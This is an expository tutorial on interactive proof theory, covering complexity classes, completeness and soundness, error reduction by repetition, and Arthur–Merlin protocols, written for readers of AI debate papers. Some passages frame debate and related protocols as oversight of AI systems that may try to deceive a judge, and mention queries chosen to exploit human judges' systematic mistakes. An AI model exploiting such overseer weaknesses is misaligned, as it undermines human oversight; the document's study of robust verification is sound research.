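# Interactive proof theory for readers of AI debate papers

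## Provers, verifiers and the complexity classes that debate papers name

Interactive proof theory is the part of computational complexity theory that studies how a weak but trusted verifier can check claims from a powerful but untrusted prover. Computer scientists developed it from the 1980s onwards, mostly with cryptography and logic in mind, and AI safety researchers have since borrowed its theorems and much of its vocabulary. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. According to its abstract, "debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE" if the judge works in polynomial time, whereas "direct judging answers only NP questions".

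To understand that sentence, a reader needs to know what counts as a question, how much work polynomial time allows, which questions belong to NP and to PSPACE, and whether PSPACE is larger than NP. Complexity theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

### Questions as languages, effort as time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of a given kind, such as "is this number prime?" Its language is the set of inputs, each a string of symbols, for which the answer is yes. With numbers written in binary, the language of primes contains 111 (seven) but not 110 (six). For a language L, "x is in L" means that the answer for x is yes, and in the basic setting a prover tries to convince a verifier of this.

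Complexity is a property of a whole language, not of a single question. A program that only has to answer "Is seven prime?" can print "yes". Likewise, "Should we interview Eve?", an example that Irving and colleagues use, has a complexity only when it stands for all questions of that form, with application files of every length.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed numbers c and k, it finishes within c·nᵏ steps on every input of length n, where length is measured in symbols. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit multiplications, or 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ for n = 100. The bound applies to the worst case, so an algorithm that is fast on average does not qualify if one input of each length is slow. When the input is a number, n is its number of digits, not its value. Testing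 whether a hundred-digit number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number is therefore an exponential-time method, although polynomial-time tests exist.

A randomized algorithm may toss coins as it runs. Consider checking whether two long algebraic formulas are the same polynomial, as (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y² are. Multiplying out the brackets can produce exponentially many terms, so it is much quicker to substitute random numbers for the variables and compare the results. Equal formulas always match. If the formulas differ and have degree at most 10, and the numbers are drawn at random from a range of 1,000 values, the chance of a false match is at most 1%. This chance depends only on the algorithm's own coin tosses, so the bound holds for any such pair of formulas, including one picked by an adversary, whereas 99% accuracy on a test set is an average over the examples in that set.

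### Six classes

A complexity class is a set of languages that machines can decide or check within a given limit on resources. Debate papers rely on six such classes.

| Class | Who computes or checks what | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| P | A machine computes the answer alone, in polynomial time | Can a traveller get from one station to another within three hours on this timetable? |
| BPP | A machine computes the answer alone, in polynomial time, with coin tosses; on every input it errs with probability at most 1/3 | Are these two formulas the same polynomial? |
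| NP | A machine checks, in polynomial time, a short witness that somebody else supplies | Does this social network contain k users who are all friends with each other? |
| PSPACE | A machine computes the answer alone, with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time | Can the first player force a win at Go, given a limit on the number of turns? |
| EXP | A machine computes the answer alone, in at most 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p | Can White force a win from this chess position, with no limit on the number of moves? |
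| NEXP | A machine checks, in exponential time, a witness that may itself be exponentially long | A short program lists the roads between exponentially many towns. Does some route visit every town exactly once? |

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. The board games must be defined on n-by-n boards of any size, because a finite table could list the answer for every position on a fixed board. With a polynomial limit on turns, a machine can explore the tree of possible games one line at a time and reuse its memory, which keeps the problem in PSPACE. Without a limit, a game can last for exponentially many moves, and chess on n-by-n boards is as hard as any problem in EXP.

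A machine that reuses its memory can do a long computation in little space. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes of up to n bits. There are about 2ⁿ candidates to test, but the running count fits into roughly n bits. A machine can likewise simulate a physical process for exponentially many steps if the state of the process stays small. One problem in NEXP, which readers from reinforcement learning may recognise, is finite-horizon planning for a team whose members each see part of the state and cannot share their observations.

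### Reductions and complete problems

A reduction translates one problem into another. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains NP with a request from an employer at Meta to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends. If the employer instead wants 300 users of whom no two are friends, one can swap "friends" and "not friends" throughout the network and run the algorithm for the original request. In general, a polynomial-time reduction from A to B is a polynomial-time function f such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A, though people often get this direction wrong.

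A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. The standard example for NP is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. Each formula is a series of brackets joined by "and", and each bracket joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in (x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z). Setting x to true and y to false makes this formula true. Tens of thousands of other problems, including the friends problem, are equivalent to 3-SAT in that either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does.

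That equivalence is coarser than it looks. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. This does not imply that every problem in NP becomes easier because, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the reductions to 3-SAT add too many variables. If a reduction turns a problem of size n into a formula with N = n² variables, an algorithm that takes 2^√N steps on the formula takes 2ⁿ steps on the original problem, so the speedup is lost. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Reductions preserve the difference between polynomial and non-polynomial time, and the classes in debate papers capture little more than that.

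### Which classes contain which

Five of the six classes form a chain, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

NP contains P because a checker that can work out the answer alone may ignore the witness, and NEXP contains EXP for the same reason. PSPACE contains NP because a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory for each. EXP contains PSPACE because a machine with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ possible states. If it repeats a state, it loops forever, so a computation that uses polynomial memory and halts must do so within exponential time.

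BPP lies between P and PSPACE, since a machine with unlimited time can try every coin sequence and count how many lead to "yes". Many theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would mean that coins never make an infeasible problem feasible. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's mathematical release of 6 October 2026 included a proof of the matching statement for algorithms with only logarithmic memory.

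Two separations in the chain, P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP, have been proved. Both follow from time hierarchy theorems, the first of which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The idea behind P ≠ EXP is to build a machine D that reads the text of a program M, of length n, runs M on that text for 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite answer. D needs only exponential time. If some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D, we could pad its text with blank lines until 2ⁿ exceeded its running time on that text. D would then run the padded program to completion and give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. So at least one of the three links between P and EXP must be strict, though nobody knows which.

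The links that matter most for debate are still open. In December 2026 Computational Complexity lists P versus NP as unsolved, and Fortnow, who believes that P ≠ NP, does not expect people or machines to prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including the infinitely many that nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. His confidence dropped from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then rose to 96% in November when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications. That proof is a major result, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that it offers no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

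P versus PSPACE is in a similar state. Ryan Williams's *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) shows that a machine can redo any computation of t steps with memory of order √(t log t). It follows that some problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length n take nearly n² steps. For general models of computation, earlier lower bounds on such problems reached only about n log n. Proving P ≠ PSPACE requires a problem in PSPACE that can't be solved in order nᵏ steps for any k, so a bound near n² is still far from enough.

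Even in the debate paper's idealised model, the advantage of debate over direct judging rests on the conjecture that NP does not equal PSPACE. If they were equal, a judge who checks a single answer could in principle settle everything that a debate can settle. If P equalled PSPACE, the judge would need no help at all. Hardly anyone expects either equality to hold.

### NP as a proof in one message

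The definition of NP already describes a proof system with two parties, a prover and a verifier. For a language L in NP, both see the input x. The prover has unlimited computing power and sends one message, a witness w of polynomial length. The verifier runs a deterministic polynomial-time check V(x, w) and accepts or rejects. If x is in L, some w makes the verifier accept, and if x is not in L, no w does. These two guarantees are called completeness and soundness, and in the next section they only have to hold with high probability.

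In the Facebook example, the witness is a list of 300 names, and the verifier looks up the 44,850 pairs among them. It doesn't matter how the prover found the names or whether the prover is honest. The group size has to be part of the input, because if it were fixed at 300, trying every group would take about n³⁰⁰ steps for n users, which is impractical but still polynomial time. But only "yes" answers come with a witness. A prover who wants to show that the network contains no such group has no obvious short message to send.

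Formal mathematics works the same way. If proofs are limited to, say, n³ symbols for a statement of n symbols, the statements that have a formal proof within the limit form a language in NP. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, so a mathematician can rely on them without trusting the AI systems that found them. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that if P equalled NP, a machine could also find such proofs efficiently.

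Later sections cover variations on this setup. The verifier may toss coins and tolerate a small chance of error. It may ask a question and choose the next one based on the reply. It may face more than one prover, either rivals, as in debate, or partners who cannot talk to each other. Some protocols require the honest prover to run in polynomial time, and some guarantee protection only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

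The parties may also have an oracle, a black-box function that an algorithm can query but not inspect. The algorithm receives each answer in a single step, however hard it would be to compute. Debate papers use oracles to model human judgement, because people can often say which of two summaries is better even though nobody can write down the rule they follow. The number of queries then measures how often a protocol has to consult the human, which is the expensive part in practice. However, some classical proofs fail once an oracle is present, including the proof of the best-known theorem about interactive proofs, as Fortnow notes.

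### Why alignment researchers use the theory

Training an AI system usually requires someone to say which outputs are good. Irving and colleagues describe levels of difficulty that correspond to complexity classes. If people can do a task, the system can learn by imitating them, which is supervised learning and corresponds to P. If people can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot's backflip, the system can learn from their judgments, which is reinforcement learning and corresponds to NP. For answers whose flaws are too subtle for the judge to find unaided, they propose debate. A later section covers how far debate reaches in the idealised model. Irving and colleagues call the correspondence an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They hope it means that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit a strong system.

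Interactive proofs also suit this problem because their guarantees against false claims hold whatever strategy a cheating prover uses. The guarantees therefore require no assumptions about what an AI system wants or whether it is trying to deceive.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made this a research area of its own. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many plans for training safe AI have people or weaker systems supervise more capable ones. It proposes using complexity theory to establish when such schemes have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can become. On debate, the agenda covers the original proposal and three successors (cross-examination, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate), and judges each insufficient in some way. Much of the difficulty lies with the oracle, because human judges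 make systematic mistakes that are correlated across people and over time. One open problem AISI lists is how to design a prover-estimator protocol that can block queries chosen to exploit these mistakes.

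## Completeness, soundness and how repetition shrinks error

A prover who sends an NP witness has to write out the whole proof before the verifier reads any of it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) compared this to proofs "written down in a book" and set out to model proofs "explained in class", where a listener can ask questions at the difficult points. Their verifier can toss coins and exchange messages with the prover, but it sometimes reaches the wrong verdict.

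### The definition

The prover and the verifier V both see the input x. V is a polynomial-time algorithm that also has a string r of random bits. The two take turns sending messages, and at the end V accepts or rejects. A prover strategy is any rule that determines the prover's next message from x and the conversation so far, however hard that rule is to compute. The conversation can contain only polynomially many symbols, because V has no time to read or write more.

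Let c and s be two probabilities with c > s. A language L has an interactive proof with completeness c and soundness error s if there is a verifier V and a prover strategy P, the honest prover, such that:

- Completeness: for every x in L, Prᵣ[V accepts x after talking to P] ≥ c.
- Soundness: for every x not in L and every prover strategy P\*, Prᵣ[V accepts x after talking to P\*] ≤ s.

The subscript r means that the probability is only over the verifier's coins, not over claims or provers. V comes first in the order of quantifiers, so an adversary who has read V's program may pick the false claim x and the strategy P\* that suit it best. V tosses its coins after that choice, and P\* learns about them only what V's messages reveal.

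A cheating prover can't improve its best chance of success by tossing coins, because its chance is then an average over deterministic strategies, which can't exceed the best of them. The 1989 journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff) takes the probability over both parties' coins, and the 1985 version takes it over only the verifier's, but this difference doesn't affect the bound. In both versions, the verifier need not know the prover's program and has to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

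IP, short for interactive polynomial time, is the class of languages that have an interactive proof with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3. The 1985 definition set a stricter limit on error, requiring both kinds to fall below 1/nᵏ for every fixed k once the input length n was large enough. Repetition makes the two definitions equivalent, as the arithmetic below shows. NP is the special case in which V tosses no coins, the prover sends a single message, c = 1 and s = 0, so every language in NP is also in IP.

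Completeness concerns only the honest prover, while soundness concerns every possible prover. A prover who sends nonsense can get a true claim rejected without violating either condition, so a rejection may mean only that the prover sent bad messages. Neither condition requires the honest prover to show that a false claim is false. Proving "no" answers requires a separate protocol, for the language of inputs whose answer is no.

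### Telling two graphs apart

A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of them, like the users and friendships in a social network. Two graphs are isomorphic if some renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece.

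A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming, so graph isomorphism is in NP. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder. The prover would have to rule out all n! renamings of n vertices, and although a feature such as being in one piece settles some pairs, nobody knows a kind of short witness that works for every pair. An interactive proof gets around this. It comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), who also gave the completeness and soundness conditions under those names. For two graphs G₀ and G₁, one round goes as follows:

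1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin b, which is 0 or 1, and secretly picks a uniformly random renaming π of the vertices.
2. It applies π to the graph G_b and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with a bit b′, its answer to the question of which graph H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if b′ = b and rejects otherwise.

If the claim is true, the graphs are not isomorphic, so H is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A prover with unlimited time can try every renaming, find out which and answer correctly every time, so completeness is 1.

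Suppose the claim is false, and some renaming σ turns G₀ into G₁. Applying a uniformly random renaming π to G₁ is the same as applying σ and then π to G₀, and σ followed by π is also a uniformly random renaming. H therefore has the same distribution whether b is 0 or 1. For example, let G₀ be the path 1–2–3 and G₁ the path 2–1–3. There are three possible paths on these vertices, one for each choice of middle vertex, and each appears as H with probability 1/3 whichever graph the verifier starts from. Seeing H gives the prover no information about b, so every strategy that answers 0 or 1 is right with probability exactly 1/2, which is the soundness error.

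The protocol works only if the coin b stays secret. A prover who saw b could repeat it, and the verifier would accept every false claim. Seeing π would help almost as much, since the prover could undo the renaming and compare the result with G₀ and G₁. Haines (2023) notes in *Interactive Proof Systems* that the same problem also has a public-coin protocol, which uses a different idea described in the next section.

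The 1985 paper already contained a similar protocol for a problem about numbers. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo m if it leaves the same remainder as some square z² on division by m. To check that y is not a residue, the verifier sends either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and asks which it sent. If y is a residue, both kinds of message look like random residues, and the prover can only guess. But this problem is in NP, because the prime factors of m serve as a witness. Goldwasser and colleagues write in the journal version that the first problems in IP not known to be in NP came from László Babai and Endre Szemerédi and concern groups of matrices. Graph non-isomorphism became the better-known example.

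In practice, the verifier often needs no help. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes graph isomorphism as easy in practice, thanks to software such as Nauty. The difficulty lies in the worst case. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, give an algorithm that takes at most n^(a·log n) steps for graphs with n vertices, where a is a constant. This is far less than exponential time but still more than polynomial. With a = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound is about 10³⁰ steps for a thousand vertices. If a polynomial-time algorithm is found, the verifier will be able to answer the question alone, and the protocol will be useful only as a teaching example.

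*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) also uses the protocol to test AI systems, with agents built on large language models as the prover. Some of the paper's test graphs derive from the Shrikhande graph and the 4×4 rook graph, which both have sixteen vertices and can't be distinguished by simple counts of neighbours and shared neighbours. They differ in how the six neighbours of a vertex are joined to each other, forming two triangles in the rook graph and a hexagon in the Shrikhande graph. All seven pairs in the test are non-isomorphic, so an agent's score measures how well it plays the honest prover. There is no need to test soundness experimentally, because the argument about random renamings covers every prover.

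### Repetition when only false claims cause errors

A soundness error of 1/2 is useless by itself, but the verifier can play again. In k rounds it tosses a fresh coin and picks a fresh renaming each time, and it accepts only if the prover answers every round correctly. The honest prover still succeeds with certainty. For a false claim, let Aᵢ be the event that the prover passes round i. Then

Pr[passes all k rounds] = Pr[A₁] · Pr[A₂ | A₁] · … · Pr[Aₖ | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁] ≤ sᵏ.

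Each factor is at most s even if the prover remembers earlier rounds and adapts to them. For any fixed history, the prover's play in round i is a strategy for a single round, and soundness limits every such strategy to a success probability of at most s. With s = 1/2, each round adds a fixed amount of work and the error after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds and below 10⁻³⁰ after 100.

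For each round to reduce the error by another factor of 1/2, the verifier must toss new coins that are independent of everything the prover has seen. If the verifier tossed b once and used it in all 20 rounds, a prover could give the same answer every time and pass with probability 1/2, as in a single round. Stretching a short random seed into a long string with a pseudorandom generator is also risky, because a prover with unlimited computing power can search all the seeds for those that fit the graphs it has already received and use them to predict the next coin.

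Such protocols have one-sided error, meaning the verifier may accept a false claim but never rejects the honest prover's proof of a true one. When the honest prover can also fail, the error is two-sided, and the verifier can no longer require success in every round. If the honest prover passes each round with probability c = 2/3, it would pass all 20 rounds with probability (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%.

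### Majority votes and the gap between c and s

With two-sided error the verifier counts. Take c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, run the protocol k times and accept if more than half of the runs end in acceptance. For a true claim we expect at least 2k/3 acceptances, so the verdict is wrong only if the count falls short of its expected value by k/6 or more. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of such an accident. If k independent quantities each lie between 0 and 1, their sum falls short of its expected value by at least t·k with probability at most exp(−2kt²). Here t = 1/6, so the error is at most

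exp(−2k/36) = exp(−k/18).

To get this down to one in a million we need k ≥ 18 · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 248.7, or 249 runs.

For a false claim, the same calculation works in the other direction, since the expected number of acceptances is at most k/3 and the prover needs more than k/2 to fool the verifier. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent outcomes, but a cheating prover may let earlier runs influence later ones. Even so, whatever has happened so far, the next run ends in acceptance with probability at most 1/3. The prover's chance of reaching a majority is therefore no greater than the chance of getting a majority of heads in k independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to those tosses.

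The same method works for any c > s, even when both lie on the same side of one half, if the verifier sets its threshold at the midpoint, (c + s)/2. With a gap of δ = c − s, a wrong verdict requires the number of accepting runs to differ from its expected value by at least kδ/2. The error is therefore at most exp(−kδ²/2), so k = 2·ln(1/ε)/δ² runs (rounded up) are enough to achieve error ε.

| Completeness c | Soundness error s | Verifier accepts if | Runs for error of at most one in a million |
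|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | every run accepts | 20 |
| 1 | 1/2 | more than 75% of runs accept | 111 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | more than 50% of runs accept | 249 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | more than 85% of runs accept | 2,764 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | more than 15% of runs accept | 2,764 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | more than 50.5% of runs accept | 276,311 |

A protocol in which the honest prover fails four times out of five can thus be as good a starting point as one in which it succeeds nine times out of ten. What decides whether repetition works is the gap. Its size is not quite all that matters for the cost, as the first two rows show: if the honest prover never fails, the verifier can reject at the first wrong answer and needs far fewer runs. (The other rows use Hoeffding's inequality, which overestimates the error somewhat, so slightly fewer runs would do.)

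In his lecture notes, Haines defines interactive proofs with c = 1 and s = 1/2 and remarks that any "noticeable" gap would suffice, which usually means a gap δ of at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. If δ = 1/n, the number of runs grows like n², and the verifier stays within polynomial time. If δ = 2⁻ⁿ, it grows like 4ⁿ, which is too many for a polynomial-time verifier. With a noticeable gap, polynomially many runs can make the error exponentially small. For example, with c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, 18n runs bring it below e⁻ⁿ. This is why the constants in the definition of IP are a matter of convention. However, the difference between 20 runs and 276,311 matters to a debate judge who has to consult people, because every run needs its own human judgments.

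### One round after another, or all at once

So far the verifier has finished each run before starting the next, which is sequential repetition. In parallel repetition it does all k runs at once, sending the k first messages together, receiving the k replies together, and so on. Twenty runs of the graph protocol take 40 messages in sequence but only two in parallel. Goldreich and colleagues state their protocol in the parallel form, with all the shuffled graphs in a single message.

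The proof for sequential repetition does not carry over directly to parallel repetition, because the prover sees every question before it answers any, so its reply to the first graph can depend on later ones. This does not help the prover in the graph protocol. If the claim is false, the k graphs together contain no information about the k coins, so any string of k answers is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

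For a single prover, the same holds in general. In a protocol with one question and one answer, let m(q) be the highest probability with which any answer can be accepted, given that the verifier asked q. For a false claim, the average of m(q) over the verifier's coins is at most s. When the prover receives k questions at once, the verifier's remaining hidden coins are independent across copies, so whatever the prover replies, all k copies accept with probability at most m(q₁) · m(q₂) · … · m(qₖ). The questions are also independent, so the average of this product equals the product of the averages, which is at most sᵏ. For protocols with more rounds, the same reasoning applies, working backwards from the last message.

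Parallel repetition thus saves rounds without weakening the bound. The argument relies on one prover seeing all the questions and choosing all the answers. It fails for several provers who can't communicate, and the error can then shrink much more slowly. A later section covers this case.

### What coins and conversation each contribute

The new verifier differs from an NP verifier in two ways. Would either be enough alone?

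Interaction adds nothing if the verifier V uses no randomness. The prover can work out every question V will ask and send the entire conversation in one message. V then checks that the questions are the ones it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. Such a conversation exists exactly when the claim is true, so the transcript is an NP witness.

A similar argument explains why the soundness error can't be zero. Suppose V tosses coins but no prover can ever make it accept a false claim. Then the prover can send a single accepting conversation and V's coins as a witness. This proves the claim even if the prover chose the coins, because no choice of coins would lead V to accept a false claim. Interactive proofs with zero soundness error therefore exist for exactly the languages in NP. By contrast, Goldreich and colleagues report that allowing the honest prover to fail does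 not enlarge the class IP, so every language in IP has a protocol in which the honest prover always succeeds.

MA is the class of problems for which the prover sends one message and the verifier then tosses coins to check it. For example, suppose the question is whether some formula of at most k symbols computes the same polynomial as a given long formula. The prover sends a short formula, and the verifier compares the two with the random-number test from the previous section. The verifier must pick the numbers after receiving the short formula, because a prover who knew them beforehand could send a wrong formula that agrees with the long one at those points. MA contains both NP and BPP, but it may be no larger than NP. Haines notes that MA equals NP if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist.

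The graph protocol needs both interaction and randomness, because the verifier learns something only by asking a question whose answer the prover could not have prepared. MA is named after Merlin, the prover, who speaks first, and Arthur, the verifier, who tosses his coins afterwards.

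## Arthur–Merlin protocols: proofs with public randomness

The graph protocol in the previous section fails if the prover sees the verifier's coin. *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (Babai, 1985) introduced a model in which the verifier hides nothing. The verifier, Arthur, sends only the results of fresh coin tosses. The prover, Merlin, has unlimited computing power and sees each result immediately. At the end, Arthur decides whether to accept by running a deterministic polynomial-time check on the input and the conversation. Such protocols are called public-coin, and those that let the verifier keep tosses secret are called private-coin.

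Arthur has no reason to send anything except his coin tosses. As Bun (2023) points out in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, Merlin could compute from them any question that Arthur could. Arthur's only advantage is that Merlin can't predict tosses Arthur hasn't made yet.

Babai and Moran (1988) explain that Babai had a modest aim for the model, which was to place certain problems about matrix groups in classes as close to NP as possible. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff instead hoped to capture everything that a verifier can check efficiently, and the private coins in their model looked more powerful than public ones.

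### Who moves first

The two basic classes differ only in the order of the messages. In both, w is Merlin's message, r is Arthur's random string, and V is the final check.

| Class | If x is in L | If x is not in L |
|---|---|---|
| MA: Merlin sends w, then Arthur tosses r | For some w, Prᵣ[V(x, w, r) accepts] ≥ 2/3 | For every w, Prᵣ[V(x, w, r) accepts] ≤ 1/3 |
| AM: Arthur sends r, then Merlin replies with w | Prᵣ[some w makes V(x, w, r) accept] ≥ 2/3 | Prᵣ[some w makes V(x, w, r) accept] ≤ 1/3 |

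In MA, Merlin's single message has to work for most coin strings, while in AM he can choose a different message for each one. Suppose V accepts exactly when Merlin's message w equals the 100-bit coin string r. If Merlin moves first, he has to guess r and succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but if he moves second, he can copy r and always succeed.

Every language in MA is also in AM, because repeating Arthur's check can outweigh the advantage Merlin gains from seeing the coins before he answers. Suppose Merlin's message has 100 bits. Arthur checks the same message with 2,496 independent coin strings and accepts the majority result, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given message passes for a false claim to 2⁻²⁰⁰. Now suppose Arthur reveals all the coins first. Merlin has 2¹⁰⁰ messages to choose from, and the chance that even one of them passes for a false claim is at most 2¹⁰⁰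 · 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the claim is true, he can send the same good message as before. Adding up the chances for all possible messages is called a union bound, and it is the main tool in this section.

### Proving that a set is large

A public-coin proof that two graphs are not isomorphic instead uses a protocol for proving that a set is large, from Goldwasser and Sipser's *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986).

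Let S be a set of m-bit strings. S may be too big to list, but Merlin can certify that any single member belongs to it. He claims that S has at least K members. Arthur should accept with noticeably higher probability if this is true than if S has at most K/2 members. There is no requirement for sizes between K/2 and K.

Arthur uses a random hash function h, which maps each m-bit string to one of 2ᵏ slots, each with a k-bit label. The function must come from a pairwise independent family, which means that for any two different strings x and x′ and any two slots y and y′,

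Prₕ[h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′] = 2⁻²ᵏ.

Any two strings therefore land in slots as if Arthur had chosen each slot independently at random. Arthur builds such a function one label bit at a time. For each bit, he picks a random subset of the input bits, takes its parity, and flips the result if another coin lands heads. This takes k(m + 1) coin tosses, while a completely random function would need exponentially many.

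In the version that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a draft textbook, present, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Both parties compute the k for which 2ᵏ lies between 2K and 4K, so that there are two to four times as many slots as claimed members. (If both ends are possible, they take the smaller k.)
2. Arthur picks h and a random slot y, and sends both to Merlin.
3. Merlin looks for a member x of S with h(x) = y, and sends it with its certificate.
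4. Arthur accepts if the certificate is valid and h(x) = y.

Let p = K/2ᵏ, which lies between 1/4 and 1/2. If S has at most K/2 members, they occupy at most K/2 slots, so the random slot y is occupied with probability at most p/2.

If S has at least K members, pick any K of them. Each lands in slot y with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities add up to p. This sum counts some outcomes more than once, because two members may land in y together. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, and each lands there with probability 2⁻²ᵏ, so subtracting p²/2 corrects for the overcount. Merlin can therefore answer with probability at least

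p − p²/2 = p(1 − p/2) ≥ 3p/4.

For K = 1,024, there are 2,048 slots and p = 1/2. Arthur accepts with probability at least 3/8 if the set is large and at most 1/4 if it is small. The previous section showed that only the gap between these probabilities matters, so both can be below one half. If Arthur does 1,769 runs and accepts when at least 5/16 of them succeed, the error falls to one in a million. Whether a run has a valid answer depends only on its own h and y, so Arthur can send all 1,769 pairs in one message, and the proof still takes two messages.

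The number of slots has to be roughly right. If there are far more slots than members, Merlin almost never has an answer, and if there are far fewer, he almost always has one. Either way, his chance of having an answer is nearly the same for large and small sets.

The protocol also shows how a proof can be sound without secrets. Knowing h and y does not help a cheating prover, because usually no right answer exists. In the private-coin graph protocol, by contrast, one of the two answers is always right, and a cheating prover fails because he doesn't know which.

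### Graph non-isomorphism without secrets

The remaining step is to find a set whose size depends on whether the graphs G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic. The set of all graphs H isomorphic to either of them is unsuitable because its size also depends on how symmetric the graphs are. On three vertices, a path has three labelled versions, one for each choice of middle vertex, while a triangle has only one. The set would have four members for a path and a triangle, and three for two paths.

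Goldwasser and Sipser's method works once each graph is paired with its automorphisms, the renamings of its vertices that leave it unchanged. Let S be the set of pairs (H, σ) in which H is isomorphic to G₀ or G₁ and σ is an automorphism of H. A graph on n vertices with k automorphisms has n!/k labelled versions, each with k automorphisms, so it contributes n! pairs. For example, the three-vertex path has 3 labelled versions with 2 automorphisms each, and the triangle has 1 labelled version with 6 automorphisms, so each graph contributes 6 pairs. S therefore has 2·n! members if G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic and n! if they are, because isomorphic graphs contribute the same pairs.

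Merlin proves that a pair (H, σ) is in the set by sending a renaming that turns H into G₀ or G₁, and Arthur checks that σ leaves H unchanged. They run the set protocol with K = 2·n!. For the path and the triangle, K = 12 and there are 32 slots, so Arthur accepts a single run with probability at least 28%, compared with at most 19% for two paths. Graph non-isomorphism is therefore in AM.

Babai and Moran give another proof, which counts automorphisms directly. If two connected graphs have a and b automorphisms, their disjoint union has ab automorphisms if the graphs are not isomorphic and 2ab if they are, because an automorphism can then also swap the two graphs.

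### What public coins cost

Goldwasser and Sipser proved that public coins can replace private coins in any interactive proof, with at most two extra messages. In a private-coin protocol with one question and one answer, a prover strategy gives one answer to each possible question. If the claim is true, the honest strategy makes the verifier accept on at least 2/3 of all possible coin strings, and if it is false, no strategy makes the verifier accept on more than 1/3. Merlin therefore has to prove that the set of coin strings on which the verifier accepts is large.

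In the graph protocol, a coin string is a pair (b, π). The honest prover succeeds on all 2·n! coin strings if the graphs are not isomorphic, and no strategy succeeds on more than n! of them if the graphs are isomorphic. These counts are the two possible sizes of the set S above.

One set test is not enough in general, because Merlin could tailor his answer to a coin string if he saw it first, whereas the original prover saw only the question. Arthur therefore tests him twice. Merlin first shows that he can answer many questions well, and commits to an answer to the one that Arthur's hash function selects. He then shows that many coin strings lead to this question and make the original verifier accept his answer. Some questions may result from many more coin strings than others. Wu, in *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games*, explains that Goldwasser and Sipser handle this by grouping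 questions of similar likelihood.

The transformation adds only two messages, but according to Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, it increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This matters when the honest prover must run in polynomial time, though not when its power is unlimited. They show that no general method that treats the original protocol as a black box can avoid this increase if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. The increase can still be avoided for particular protocols. For example, if the verifier tosses only logarithmically many coins, the prover can go through every coin string in polynomial time.

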